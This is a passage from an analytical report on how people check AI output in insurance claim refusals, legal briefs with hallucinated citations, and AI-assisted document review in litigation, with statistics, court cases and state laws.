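A better method is for independent doctors to re-examine a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. If they checked 300 and found 30 wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would be about 7% to 14%. The federal health department's inspector general used this method for Medicare Advantage in a 2022 report, and judged that 13% of the sampled prior authorisation requests that had been refused met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below the 75% in the earlier appeal figures, which cover different years, but it is still a lot of patients. A random sample of refusals would also miss patients whose doctors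 never asked for approval because they expected a refusal or found the paperwork too much. These patients may account for part of the fall in treatment under WISeR.

### What state laws require of the doctor

Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may refuse cover on grounds of medical necessity. Washington's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) uses similar wording. *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (National Law Review, 2026) compares Washington's law with three others, and *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026) describes a stricter Texas law.

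| State | Who decides a refusal | Limit on software | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Licensed physician or competent health professional | AI may not refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity | January 2025 |
| Texas | A person | No use of algorithms to refuse benefits | 2025 law |
| Washington | Licensed physician or health professional | AI may not be the sole means of refusal | June 2026 |
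| Iowa | Qualified reviewer or clinical peer | AI may not be the sole basis for refusal | July 2026 |
| Georgia | Human reviewer, with a clinical peer taking part | AI may not supersede the peer's judgment | January 2027 |
| Utah | Person using independent medical judgment | No relying solely on another source's recommendation | January 2027 |

None of these provisions sets a minimum time for a review. Washington requires insurers to decide standard electronic requests within three days and urgent ones within one. These deadlines protect patients from delay, but a busy insurer could meet them by giving each case less attention.

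California and Washington come closest to setting a minimum for the information a reviewer must consider. They require the reviewer to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Nobody could do that in 1.2 seconds, so the rule implies some minimum time. It is less clear whether a doctor who reads only an AI's summary of the history would comply. Omissions from the summary would also be hard to notice, as they are in AI-drafted notes.

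Utah's wording on independence is the strongest apart from the Texas ban, but the word "solely" weakens it, because a doctor who sees the AI's recommendation, glances at the file and agrees has not relied solely on the AI. None of the laws in the table requires the doctor to form a view before seeing the recommendation, which would address anchoring. They also do little about pressure from employers, such as the monthly scorecards Cigna sent its medical directors showing how many PXDX cases they had handled. Khan notes that an early version of a California bill on critical infrastructure would have banned performance targets that push workers to accept an AI's advice, and insurance laws could include a similar ban.

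Washington's law forbids any algorithm to refuse care as medically unnecessary without human review. This applies even to a fixed list like PXDX, which would fall outside the law's definition of AI as technology that trains statistical models on data. But the law's rule on who may refuse covers requests made before treatment, whereas Cigna's batches were bills for tests already done. California's law also covers reviews after treatment. Neither law is likely to help much with nH Predict or WISeR, because federal law governs Medicare and can override claims based on state law, as the UnitedHealth case shows.

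Washington will also require insurers to report what percentage of their refusals involved AI. That will show how widely they use it, but not how many people they refuse wrongly. The state's insurance commissioner can audit insurers' policies and procedures for using AI, and would learn more by having independent doctors re-examine a few hundred refusals chosen at random.

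## Drafting court filings

A court filing goes to an opponent with every reason to find fault with it and then to a judge, whereas a patient whose insurer wrongly refuses cover may never appeal. When either the opponent or the judge finds AI errors in a filing, the judge often explains in a public order what went wrong. These orders describe failures of human review in unusual detail, but only those that someone noticed.

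A lawyer or an assistant gives an AI tool the papers in the case and asks for a first draft of the filing. A general chatbot writes largely from what it learned in training. A legal research tool first retrieves decisions from a database and then writes from them, which should make it less likely to invent decisions. The lawyer then edits, checks, signs and files the draft. In US federal courts, the signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry and that the arguments have a basis in law.

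AI can also introduce errors after the research is finished. In Bloomberg Government's *Texas Attorney Sanctioned Over AI-Generated Citations in Filing*, a lawyer said he found his cases on Westlaw, a legal database, then pasted his draft into a ChatGPT tool to improve the writing. The tool altered some citations and added others. In England, a senior prosecutor cited a nonexistent case to the High Court, apparently after an internet search returned an AI answer, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). Lawyers therefore need to check the whole final version, including text they believe is their own.

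### Four checks on a citation

Most of the errors in these orders concern authorities, which are the earlier decisions and statutes that support an argument. The first three examples below come from two 2026 federal appeals court orders, *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tennessee* (Bush, 2026) and *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026).

| Check | What an error looks like | What finds it |
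|---|---|---|
| The authority exists | *Berg v. Knox County*, supposedly a 2024 decision, which the court that had supposedly issued it could not find in its own archive | A database search |
| The quotation is exact | Three quotations from *Fox v. Vice*, a real Supreme Court decision that contains none of them | A text search of the decision |
| The case supports the point | *Lewis v. Brown & Root*, which a brief said had reversed a sanction, although it affirmed one | Reading the decision |
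| The case is still good law | A real decision that a higher court has since overturned | A citator, which tracks how later courts have treated a decision |

The first check takes little effort because the answer is yes or no and can be looked up in a database. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service that matches citations against more than 18 million in its records. Developers can use it to check a whole brief at once. Checking a quotation takes little longer once the reviewer has the decision open.

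The third check requires a lawyer to read the decision, separate what the court decided from what it said in passing, and compare the holding with the sentence in the brief. If a brief cites 30 cases, confirming that they exist takes half an hour at one minute each, while reading them takes ten hours at 20 minutes each. A lawyer who researched the brief without AI would already have done much of that reading, so skipping it may account for a large part of the time AI appears to save. For the fourth check, commercial citators give a quick warning but require a subscription, and the lawyer still has to work out whether a later court rejected the part of the decision the brief relies on.

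Even the first check, looking up the citation, can mislead. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made AI citations notorious, the judge attached an invented decision to his order as a warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that both major legal databases initially included the invented decision's full text and added links, some of which led to other invented cases. Both databases corrected this within days. A false citation can also lead to a real but unrelated decision, so the lawyer has to read at least the name and subject of the case that appears.

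Bush quotes an earlier ruling that AI is more likely to invent authorities when few or no real ones support what the user asked for. A lawyer with a weak argument may therefore be more likely to receive a false citation, while also having more reason to want it to be real.

A brief can have perfect citations and still be bad. Hicks reports a test by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes made unnecessary concessions or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to catch these mistakes. Opposing counsel will usually point out an invented case but has no reason to flag a needless concession.

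### The hallucination database

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps the main public record of AI-invented material in court. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on such material. An allegation by the other side is normally not enough, though he makes some exceptions where AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. Some of the decisions only warn the person responsible.

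The number of recorded court decisions involving AI hallucinations in filings grew quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. The total reached 1,455 in May 2026 and 2,184 in October. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported 2,334 in late November.

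However, the number of new cases now appears to be falling. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

Part of the fall may be due to the time decisions take to reach the database. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, so 944 of the 2,334 cases date from before 2026. The database held only 712 cases at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have added around 230 older decisions afterwards, raising the earlier total by about a third. Similar additions could account for the third-quarter fall, since that figure would need to rise by only 23% to match the first quarter's. The fourth quarter is harder to explain this way, because at its current pace it would end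 at about 200 cases, less than half the first quarter's total.

Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 US entries in October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. The lawyer entries rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the part of 2026 that was covered. Only 116 of the 587 recorded a professional sanction. An amount of money, which could be a fine or the other side's legal fees, appeared in 158, with a median of $3,000.

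This count proves that lawyers sign filings that contain errors, and it sets a minimum for how many. It can't give the AI's error rate or the lawyers' catch rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. The count also depends on how often someone notices an error and how often the court then writes about it. If the 587 entries were half of all the faulty filings by US lawyers, the total would be about 1,200, and if they were one in a hundred, it would be about 59,000.

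Comparisons within the database have the same weakness. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) examined 114 cases involving US lawyers and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Small firms probably have less time and fewer people to check citations. But they also make up much of the profession, and large firms may be better able to correct mistakes before a court writes about them. ChatGPT appears more often than any other named tool, but Vaquill found that most entries don't identify the tool. Roughly 30 to 40 entries name a product sold to lawyers, so lawyers who buy a specialist tool still need to check its output.

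The trend in cases is a little more informative. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at firms over the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use is growing and courts are as alert as before, a real fall in cases would mean fewer noticeable errors per AI-assisted filing. But the errors may also be getting harder to notice. Elrod wrote in February 2026 that they are now often false quotations or false statements of law attributed to real cases.

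### Which check the lawyers skipped

In *Mata*, two New York lawyers opposed a motion to dismiss an injury claim by citing at least six cases that ChatGPT had invented. A database search would have shown that the cases did not exist. When opposing counsel and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The court ordered the lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000.

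Lawyers still skip this check. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, the plaintiffs' lawyers filed three briefs over five months with 15 invented cases and eight fabricated quotations (NWSidebar, *Parade of Horribles*, 2026). Looking up the 15 cases, at a minute or two each, would have taken half an hour at most. A $15,500 fine and the defendants' legal fees cost two lawyers a total of $110,204.38 (Vaquill, *Oregon AI Sanction*, 2026). The judge also permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims. Oregon's appeals court has imposed smaller penalties, including $2,000 in December 2025 for two fake citations and a fake quotation (Mealey's, *Oregon Appeals Court Sanctions Attorney Over Fake Cites, Quotes*, 2025). Konnath's *Ore. Atty Sanctioned $10K For Brief With Fabricated Citations* (2026) reports a $10,000 penalty three months later.

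A database search would not have caught the errors in *Fletcher*, because the order lists no invented cases. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in one reply brief. Fifteen of the quotations were attributed to court decisions and one to the opponent's brief. The lawyer had skipped the second and third checks, and had also failed to check the facts of her own case. Her brief said that the other side had never served a formal motion for sanctions, when it had.

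The court itself found these errors. The lawyer blamed free legal databases, so the court checked their summaries of the cited cases and found none of the false quotations in them. It fined her $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been candid.

In *Whiting*, the opposing side first raised the problem in a footnote. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Tennessee and three other states, then found more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements. It ordered the two lawyers to supply a copy of every authority, highlight each passage they had quoted and explain how they had checked the citations. They refused, arguing that the order was void because a clerk had signed it. The court ordered each lawyer to pay $15,000, and both together to pay their opponents' legal fees and double costs. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations*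 (2026) notes that the court never established whether the lawyers had used AI. But its request for highlighted copies is a good model for an organisation that wants evidence of review, because a lawyer can't highlight a quotation that doesn't appear in the source.

In *United States v. Farris*, decided by the same court, a court-appointed defence lawyer had told a staff member to upload documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel, a specialist tool, and generate first drafts of the appeal briefs (Reed Smith, *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs*). His main brief misquoted a real case and misrepresented what it decided. The court removed him from the case and denied him payment (State Bar of Michigan, *e-Journal Summary*, 2026). It warned that lawyers need to understand these risks even when the tool comes from a trusted legal supplier (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). In *Fivehouse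 v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a former federal prosecutor received a public reprimand for the same kinds of error.

Even a lawyer who knows about an error may correct the wrong thing. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case in which the defendants complained that the plaintiffs had made up quotations and statements of law in their brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The *Couvrette* lawyers' correction, which the judge called a cover-up, similarly deleted invented cases but kept the statements of law those cases were supposed to support.

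A second reviewer may not help either. If the second reviewer assumes the first has read the cases, they may both sign a filing without reading them. In April 2026 the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a bankruptcy judge for AI-generated errors that opposing lawyers had found in a filing. The firm said that people had not followed its rules requiring them to verify AI output, and that a second review had also missed the errors. In *Couvrette*, a local lawyer had to pay 15% of the $94,704.38 in fees and costs because he had not participated meaningfully (Mealey's, *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees*, 2026). A Delaware federal judge, however, fined two lawyers but spared their local colleague, who said he had received the brief at the last minute (Law360, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

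### Tests of research tools and trials of lawyers using them

The best-known error rates for legal research tools come from a Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues, who tested LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products in 2024. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of questions. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it, so their figures include errors that a lawyer would miss by only checking that the source exists. Even at the 17% rate, a lawyer who asked ten such questions would have an 84% chance of getting at least one bad answer, if the errors were independent. But many of the questions were deliberately difficult, and the products have changed since. According to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Charlotin found that most suppliers had overclaimed in their marketing,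 though they have become more cautious.

In a newer test, published in October 2025, the testing company Vals AI reported that four AI products scored between 74% and 78% on about 200 US legal research questions, while lawyers working without AI scored 69%. The results don't show whether the products in the Stanford study have improved, because neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part. They do suggest that lawyers working without AI also make many mistakes. Harvey's 2026 test used whole briefs instead of research questions, and found that even strong models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

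Randomised trials show gains from working with AI, although the main ones tested law students. In a 2023 trial by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 60 students did four legal tasks with or without GPT-4. AI made them much faster but improved quality only slightly and inconsistently. In a 2025 trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, 127 students did six tasks with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources before answering, with OpenAI's o1-preview, which relied on its training, or without AI.

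Vincent AI and o1-preview both improved the quality of the work in four of the six tasks. Where the productivity gains were statistically significant, they ranged from about 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and from 34% to 140% with o1-preview. Students who used o1-preview produced more hallucinations, while those who used Vincent AI produced about as many as those without AI. A good retrieval tool like Vincent AI may therefore let lawyers work faster without producing more hallucinations. However, the students had no client or judge and did not have to vouch for every citation with a signature. The trials don't show how much of the productivity gain would remain if the students had read every case.

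### When the error is in the judge's order

In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that contained serious errors. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals's opinion in a securities case contained false quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate's order temporarily blocking a state law against diversity programmes in public schools named the wrong parties and misquoted the law. Lawyers found the errors in both orders after publication.

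In letters to Senator Charles Grassley that October, both judges confirmed that their staff had used AI. An intern working for Neals had used ChatGPT for research, against the judge's rules, and a law clerk working for Wingate had used Perplexity to help draft the order. Both judges said the drafts went out before their usual review was complete. The sign-off failed because the documents were released without it, as was the uncorrected brief in the Florida case described earlier.

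These failures are more serious than a lawyer's, because a judge's order takes legal effect before the parties can check it. Neals responded with a written AI policy. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review each draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached. The copies are stronger evidence of a check than a policy is, but someone still has to read them. In interim guidance issued in July, the office that administers the federal courts had already told judges and staff to verify AI output independently and cautioned them against delegating core judicial functions to AI. It also encouraged individual courts to set their own policies.

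### What the professional rules require

The American Bar Association (ABA), the main US lawyers' organisation, published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. It advises that lawyers must verify AI output to an appropriate degree, and that managers must set clear policies on its use. How much lawyers must check depends on the tool and the task, according to a passage that Vaquill quotes. The opinion also says that a lawyer who has tested a tool on a small set of contracts may not need to check its summaries of the rest.

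That flexibility makes sense for a large pile of contracts, and lawyers who sort documents for litigation already use statistical sampling. It works badly for citations in a brief. If one of 20 citations is false, a lawyer who checks five at random has a 75% chance of missing it. Bush adopts a stricter rule for court filings, which should include only citations that a lawyer has personally "read and verified".

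Some courts have added their own rules. Oregon Courts tell people who prepare filings with AI to verify that each case exists and contains the quotations attributed to it, and to check paraphrases. In May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. The Fifth Circuit considered a rule in 2024 that would have required lawyers to certify either that they had not used AI or that a person had checked its output. It decided against the rule because lawyers already had a duty to be accurate.

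In June 2025, the High Court of England and Wales issued guidance in *Ayinde* after lawyers in two cases had relied on fictitious authorities. The court said that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. It warned that penalties could include contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, referral to the police. It also said that guidance alone was not enough, and that heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical steps to make sure lawyers comply.

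The problem continued after that guidance. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) describes a search of published judgments that found at least 25 cases in 2026 affected by undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. Checking citations would not have revealed the problem in one case, where a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn interviews with a victim's mother into a statement that would make a judge weep.

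### Whether signatures and sanctions are enough

The traditional view is that courts need no special system for AI because a lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for it, opponents and judges find the worst errors, and sanctions give everyone else a reason to be careful. This view has some merit. Opposing counsel provides an independent check that most patients and borrowers don't have, and the recent fall in cases is consistent with lawyers becoming more careful.

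The courts sound less confident. When the Fifth Circuit rejected the certification rule, it concluded that the existing rules were sufficient to deter misconduct with AI. In *Fletcher*, it still considered those rules well equipped to punish such misconduct, but said the problem was getting worse. A month later, Bush wrote that smaller fines had "plainly been inadequate", because the cases kept coming. Both opinions came before the reported fall, but if Charlotin is right that better technology explains most of it, the fall is weak evidence that lawyers are checking more carefully.

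Sanctions are also unpredictable. Kegler Brown, a law firm, compares recent appeals decisions and finds that courts agree on the duty to verify but disagree on how harshly to punish lawyers who don't. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit case in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions for "an astonishing number" of erroneous citations.

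The financial incentive to check may also be weak. In Vaquill's figures, 27% of the decisions involving US lawyers mention an amount of money, typically around $3,000. If one faulty brief in ten led to a written decision, penalties of that size would average about $80 per faulty brief, less than most lawyers charge for an hour of checking. Embarrassment and lost clients probably matter more, and a few penalties are far larger. But deterrence works best on people who know they are taking a risk, and a lawyer who trusts the draft may not realize it could be wrong.

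Pfefferkorn supports much wider certification and training, but expects some lawyers to certify that they understand AI's faults and then file a faulty brief anyway. It seems more promising to require something that parties could produce only by checking their citations. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) reports a proposal to make parties attach copies of any unpublished cases they cite. This would expose many invented cases, and requiring parties to highlight the passages they quote would expose false quotations. The judge would still have to check whether each case supports the argument, but the copies and highlighting would make that easier. The burden would be heavier for people without lawyers, who may have no access to paid databases and who account for most of the US entries.

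Courts could also run every new filing through a citation database before a judge reads it. This would catch many of the errors that are easiest to detect, regardless of who made them, and would give the first usable count of filings from which to calculate an error rate. To find errors that are harder to detect, court staff or independent lawyers could fully check a random sample of briefs, including those no opponent had challenged. Many of the faulty briefs they found would probably never have appeared in Charlotin's database.

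## Sorting documents for disclosure in litigation

Lawyers who sort documents for litigation routinely check random samples for errors, which courts do not yet do with briefs. Software may mark 450,000 of a company's emails as not needing review, and people then read a random sample of them to estimate how many relevant ones it missed. Few clinics or insurers could estimate their own missed errors this well.

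### How software sorts the documents

Each side in a lawsuit usually has to give the other the relevant documents it holds, including those that harm its own case. This is called discovery in the US and disclosure in England. In both systems the search must be reasonable and proportionate to the dispute, so a party doesn't have to find every relevant document. As with a brief, a lawyer in a US federal court must sign to certify that they made a reasonable inquiry.

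The Competition Appeal Tribunal's 2025 ruling in *Dr Liza Lovdahl Gormsen v Meta Platforms, Inc. and Others*, a claim on behalf of about 46.6 million UK Facebook users, describes two ways to sort documents with software. In both, lawyers first narrow the collection, for example with search terms and date ranges.

Meta's witness described active learning, in which reviewers label documents as relevant or not and the software ranks the rest by how closely they resemble the relevant ones. Reviewers read from the top of the list, and the software updates the ranking as they label more. They stop when relevant documents have become scarce and a sample of the unread ones suggests that few remain.

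The claimant's witness described a language model that works from written instructions:

1. Lawyers describe the case and what makes a document relevant.
2. They run the instructions on a small sample that people have already labelled, and revise them until the results are good enough.
3. The model scores each document from 1 (not relevant) to 4 (very relevant) and gives a short explanation. A score of 0 means that it failed to process the document.
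4. People read everything scored 0, 3 or 4 and check some of the documents scored 1. They read the borderline documents, scored 2, until active learning predicts that hardly any relevant ones remain.

Language models are attractive partly because they are cheap. The *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026) reports that, of the 23 respondents who gave per-document prices for both AI review and review by lawyers, 18 put AI review in a lower price band.

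### Recall, precision and the discarded pile

Recall is the share of relevant documents that the process finds. Precision is the share of the documents it marks as relevant that really are. A system could reach 100% recall by marking every document as relevant, but its precision would be very low.

Suppose a system sorts 500,000 documents and marks 50,000 as relevant. Lawyers read those and agree that 80% are relevant. They also read a random sample of 1,500 from the 450,000 discarded documents and find 9 relevant ones. That is 0.6% of the sample, which implies about 2,700 relevant documents in the discarded pile.

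| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 40,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Discarded (estimated) | 2,700 | 447,300 | 450,000 |
| Total | 42,700 | 457,300 | 500,000 |

Precision is 80%, and recall is 40,000 out of 42,700, or about 94%. The recall figure is uncertain because it depends on only nine documents. With 95% confidence, the discarded pile contains between about 1,200 and 5,100 relevant documents, so recall is between roughly 89% and 97%.

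The elusion rate is the share of discarded documents that are relevant. It can be reassuringly low even when recall is poor. If the system had marked only 5,000 of 500,000 documents as relevant and been right about 4,000, an elusion rate of 0.6% would mean 2,970 missed documents and recall of 57%.

Lawyers can also estimate recall from a random sample of the whole collection, but the sample must contain enough relevant documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) gives a figure of roughly 385 for a margin of error of about five percentage points. Lawyers would have to read about 4,500 documents to find that many in the example, or 38,500 if only 1% of the collection were relevant.

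The decision to stop can also bias the result. If a team samples the unread documents, misses its target, reviews some more and samples again, it may eventually pass by luck. A test with a 5% chance of wrongly passing an inadequate review has a 23% chance of doing so at least once in five independent attempts. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) found that most stopping rules for active learning had no valid statistical guarantee, and presented sampling rules that have one.

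### How courts came to accept it

In February 2012, Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, became the first US judge to approve computer-assisted review, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe & MSL Group* (Peck, 2012). He held that it was acceptable "in appropriate cases" (quoted in K&L Gates, *Magistrate Judge Peck Issues Written Opinion Addressing Computer-Assisted Review*). A district judge upheld his orders that April over the plaintiffs' objections. Peck's later decisions in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015) and *Hyles v. City of New York* (2016) helped make the practice routine and left the choice of method to the party handing over the documents.

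England followed in 2016. According to Mills's *The Use of AI in Disclosure*, the High Court endorsed predictive coding (an umbrella term that includes active learning) in *Pyrrho v MWB*, where both sides agreed to it. In *Brown v BCA Trading*, the court ordered it although the parties disagreed.

Courts have been more cautious about language models. In December 2025, the Competition Appeal Tribunal found Meta's plan to use active learning workable but declined to prescribe any tool. It said AI review is not "experimental" when it supplements human review, though it shared some of Meta's doubts about whether a language model could handle a case that large. *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (Winston & Strawn, January 2026) reported that no US authority had yet declared generative AI reasonable for deciding which documents are relevant.

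*Schulte v. LinkedIn* changed that in June. LinkedIn told the plaintiffs that a language-model tool, Relativity aiR, would make the final decisions on relevance, and that people would check samples from each category (DLA Piper, 2026). Laurel Beeler, a federal magistrate judge in California, treated the tool as another form of technology-assisted review and let LinkedIn go ahead. However, the plaintiffs never challenged the AI's role in making the final decisions (ComplexDiscovery, *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*), so the order is weak evidence of how a court would respond to such a challenge.

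### Language models against human reviewers

In June 2026, Robert Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of Relativity aiR with 24 people who had used active learning to review the same 45,004 documents, taken from a public archive on the opioid industry. An expert labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents and judged 73 relevant. By his labels, the AI had 88% recall and the human team 64%, but the AI's precision was lower, at 29% against 39%. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that the AI review took 18 hours of one lawyer's time and the team's review took 1,123 hours.

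The comparison was not like for like. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, point out that the AI's decisions counted as final, whereas the team's process found a document only if the software selected it and a reviewer agreed. They calculated recall for both tools under each arrangement:

| Who decides | Language model | Active learning |
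|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 88% | 97% |
| Software, then the reviewers | 59.5% | 64% |

The active learning software reached 97% by selecting about three-quarters of the collection, so reviewers had to narrow its selection down. In doing so, they rejected about a third of the documents that the expert considered relevant. These false overrides explain most of the gap in the headlines.

Cormack and Grossman also found that another form of active learning, trained on 2,000 of the reviewers' decisions, roughly matched the language model. They developed that method themselves, so other researchers should test it too. The study covers only one case, about a scandal so well known that the language model may have learned about it in training.

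The most worrying result is that the human team's own quality check overstated how many of the relevant documents the team had found. The team sampled the discarded documents in the standard way and concluded that it had found 100% of the relevant ones, but the expert sampled the whole collection and estimated 64%. Cameron explains that when a reviewer wrongly rejects a relevant document, the software learns from the mistake and the standard check can't detect the error.

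The same could happen in the worked example. If reviewers wrongly rejected a tenth of the 40,000 relevant documents that the software had marked, recall would fall from 94% to 84%. Lawyers could not detect this fall by sampling the 450,000 documents the software discarded. They should therefore also sample the documents that reviewers rejected, and have someone who doesn't know the earlier decisions label them.

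### Disputes over prompts and error rates

The plaintiffs in *Schulte* asked for LinkedIn's elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the AI. Judge Beeler refused because they had not identified a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn was producing (eDiscovery Today, *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied*, 2026). Such a deficiency is hard for the plaintiffs to identify because the best evidence of missing documents is in files that only LinkedIn can open.

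Days later, the same court approved a much more open arrangement in *James v. Cerebras*, a copyright case about training data. The parties had agreed to it themselves. Twigger, in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, describes its main requirements for a party that uses AI to decide what to hand over:

- It discloses the model, its version and all the prompts, and sends any change to a prompt within three business days.
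- It samples the discarded documents at 95% confidence with a margin of two percentage points, and reports recall, precision and elusion.
- It discusses corrective measures with the other side if elusion exceeds 3%.
- People confirm every decision about legal privilege.

Twigger, a lawyer who specialises in discovery, says she would never have agreed to these terms and considers the 3% limit fairly aggressive. How strict the limit is depends on the collection. In the worked example, 3% elusion would mean 13,500 missed documents and recall of 75%, within the 70–80% that she says courts have generally treated as defensible. In the version where the software marked only 5,000 documents, the same rate would mean recall of 21%, so a limit on recall would be safer.

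The argument for disclosing prompts is that they define what counts as relevant. If that definition is too narrow and the lawyers also use it to label the validation sample, recall will look excellent even though whole categories of relevant documents are never disclosed. But prompts can reveal a lawyer's strategy, and some US courts have protected them as a lawyer's work product. A reasonable compromise would be to disclose the definition of relevance and the validation results but keep the rest of the prompt confidential.

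Expert witnesses have less protection, because US rules require them to disclose the basis for their opinions. In May 2026, in a case against Shell, a federal court in Connecticut ordered an environmental group to hand over the prompts its expert had used to find documents, then paused the order while the group objected (Mayer Brown, 2026). By December, a district judge had held that prompts used to choose an expert's documents are part of the basis for her opinions, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026). Nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts in that case.

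Error rates can also leave out relevant documents that search terms removed before the AI started. LinkedIn used 25 search strings to reduce its collection to 204,444 documents. If search terms catch 80% of the relevant documents and the AI finds 94% of those, overall recall is 75%. To account for this, the *Cerebras* protocol requires a separate test of the documents that the search terms exclude.

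### What recall leaves out

Recall is calculated as if the lawyers' labels were correct, but lawyers disagree about which documents are relevant. Cormack and Grossman measure agreement between two reviewers as the number of documents both marked relevant, divided by the number that at least one did. Agreement ranged from 16% to 35% in earlier studies of professional reviewers. Even when one expert judged the same documents twice, it was only 60–81%. If he marked the same number each time, his second review would have found between 75% and 89% of the documents he had marked in the first, which is lower than a recall of 94%.

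The AI can also influence the labels. When Keeling and colleagues showed their expert the AI's reasons for selecting documents he had rejected, he decided that ten were relevant. He may have misjudged them the first time, or the AI's reasons may have misled him. Cameron notes that no second expert checked these changes, and that nobody tested whether the AI's reasons could also persuade him to reject documents he had marked relevant.

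Recall also gives a memo that could decide the case the same weight as a routine calendar invitation. If one crucial document were among the 450,000 discarded, a sample of 1,500 would have a 0.3% chance of including it. Lawyers are more likely to find such a document if they search separately for the people, dates and events that matter most, but no random sample of practical size will show that they have found everything important.

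Relevant documents need a separate check for privilege because the party may be entitled to withhold some of them, such as confidential legal advice. In this check, disclosing a privileged document is a more serious mistake than withholding one that should be disclosed. If 500 of the 40,000 relevant documents were privileged and lawyers recognised 98% of those 500, ten would go to the opponent. A court can order their return, but the opponent may already have read them. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) treats human review of the AI's privilege decisions as part of a lawyer's duty to supervise.

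### Why lawyers can measure their errors

Lawyers can measure what the model missed more easily than clinicians can, mainly because the collection is fixed. The discarded emails are still on the server, and a lawyer can open one and judge it in minutes, whereas researchers in the MASAI breast-screening trial had to wait two years to count interval cancers. Lawyers also draw the sample from the same collection they need to assess, sorted by the same model with the same instructions. A clinic that audits this month's AI notes has to assume that next month's will be similar.

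The opponent also wants the missing documents and has lawyers to look for gaps. The lawyers may notice that one side of an email exchange is missing, or that a third party has produced a message the company did not. Most patients could not check their own medical records for gaps in this way.

Courts add pressure by holding a named person responsible. In the Meta case, the Competition Appeal Tribunal required a designated solicitor to oversee the disclosure and, with someone from Meta, sign a statement verifying it. It recommended that this solicitor work separately from the team arguing the case, so they could resist pressure from that team. It also recommended logs of who reviewed what, and comparisons of reviewers' decisions on the same documents.

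None of this guarantees that the opponent will see the results, as *Schulte* shows. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) advises parties who want error rates to require them in their agreement before discovery begins. Banks also keep their closed alerts and could sample them in the same way, but they have no opponent asking to see what they missed.

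## Clearing fraud and money-laundering alerts in banks

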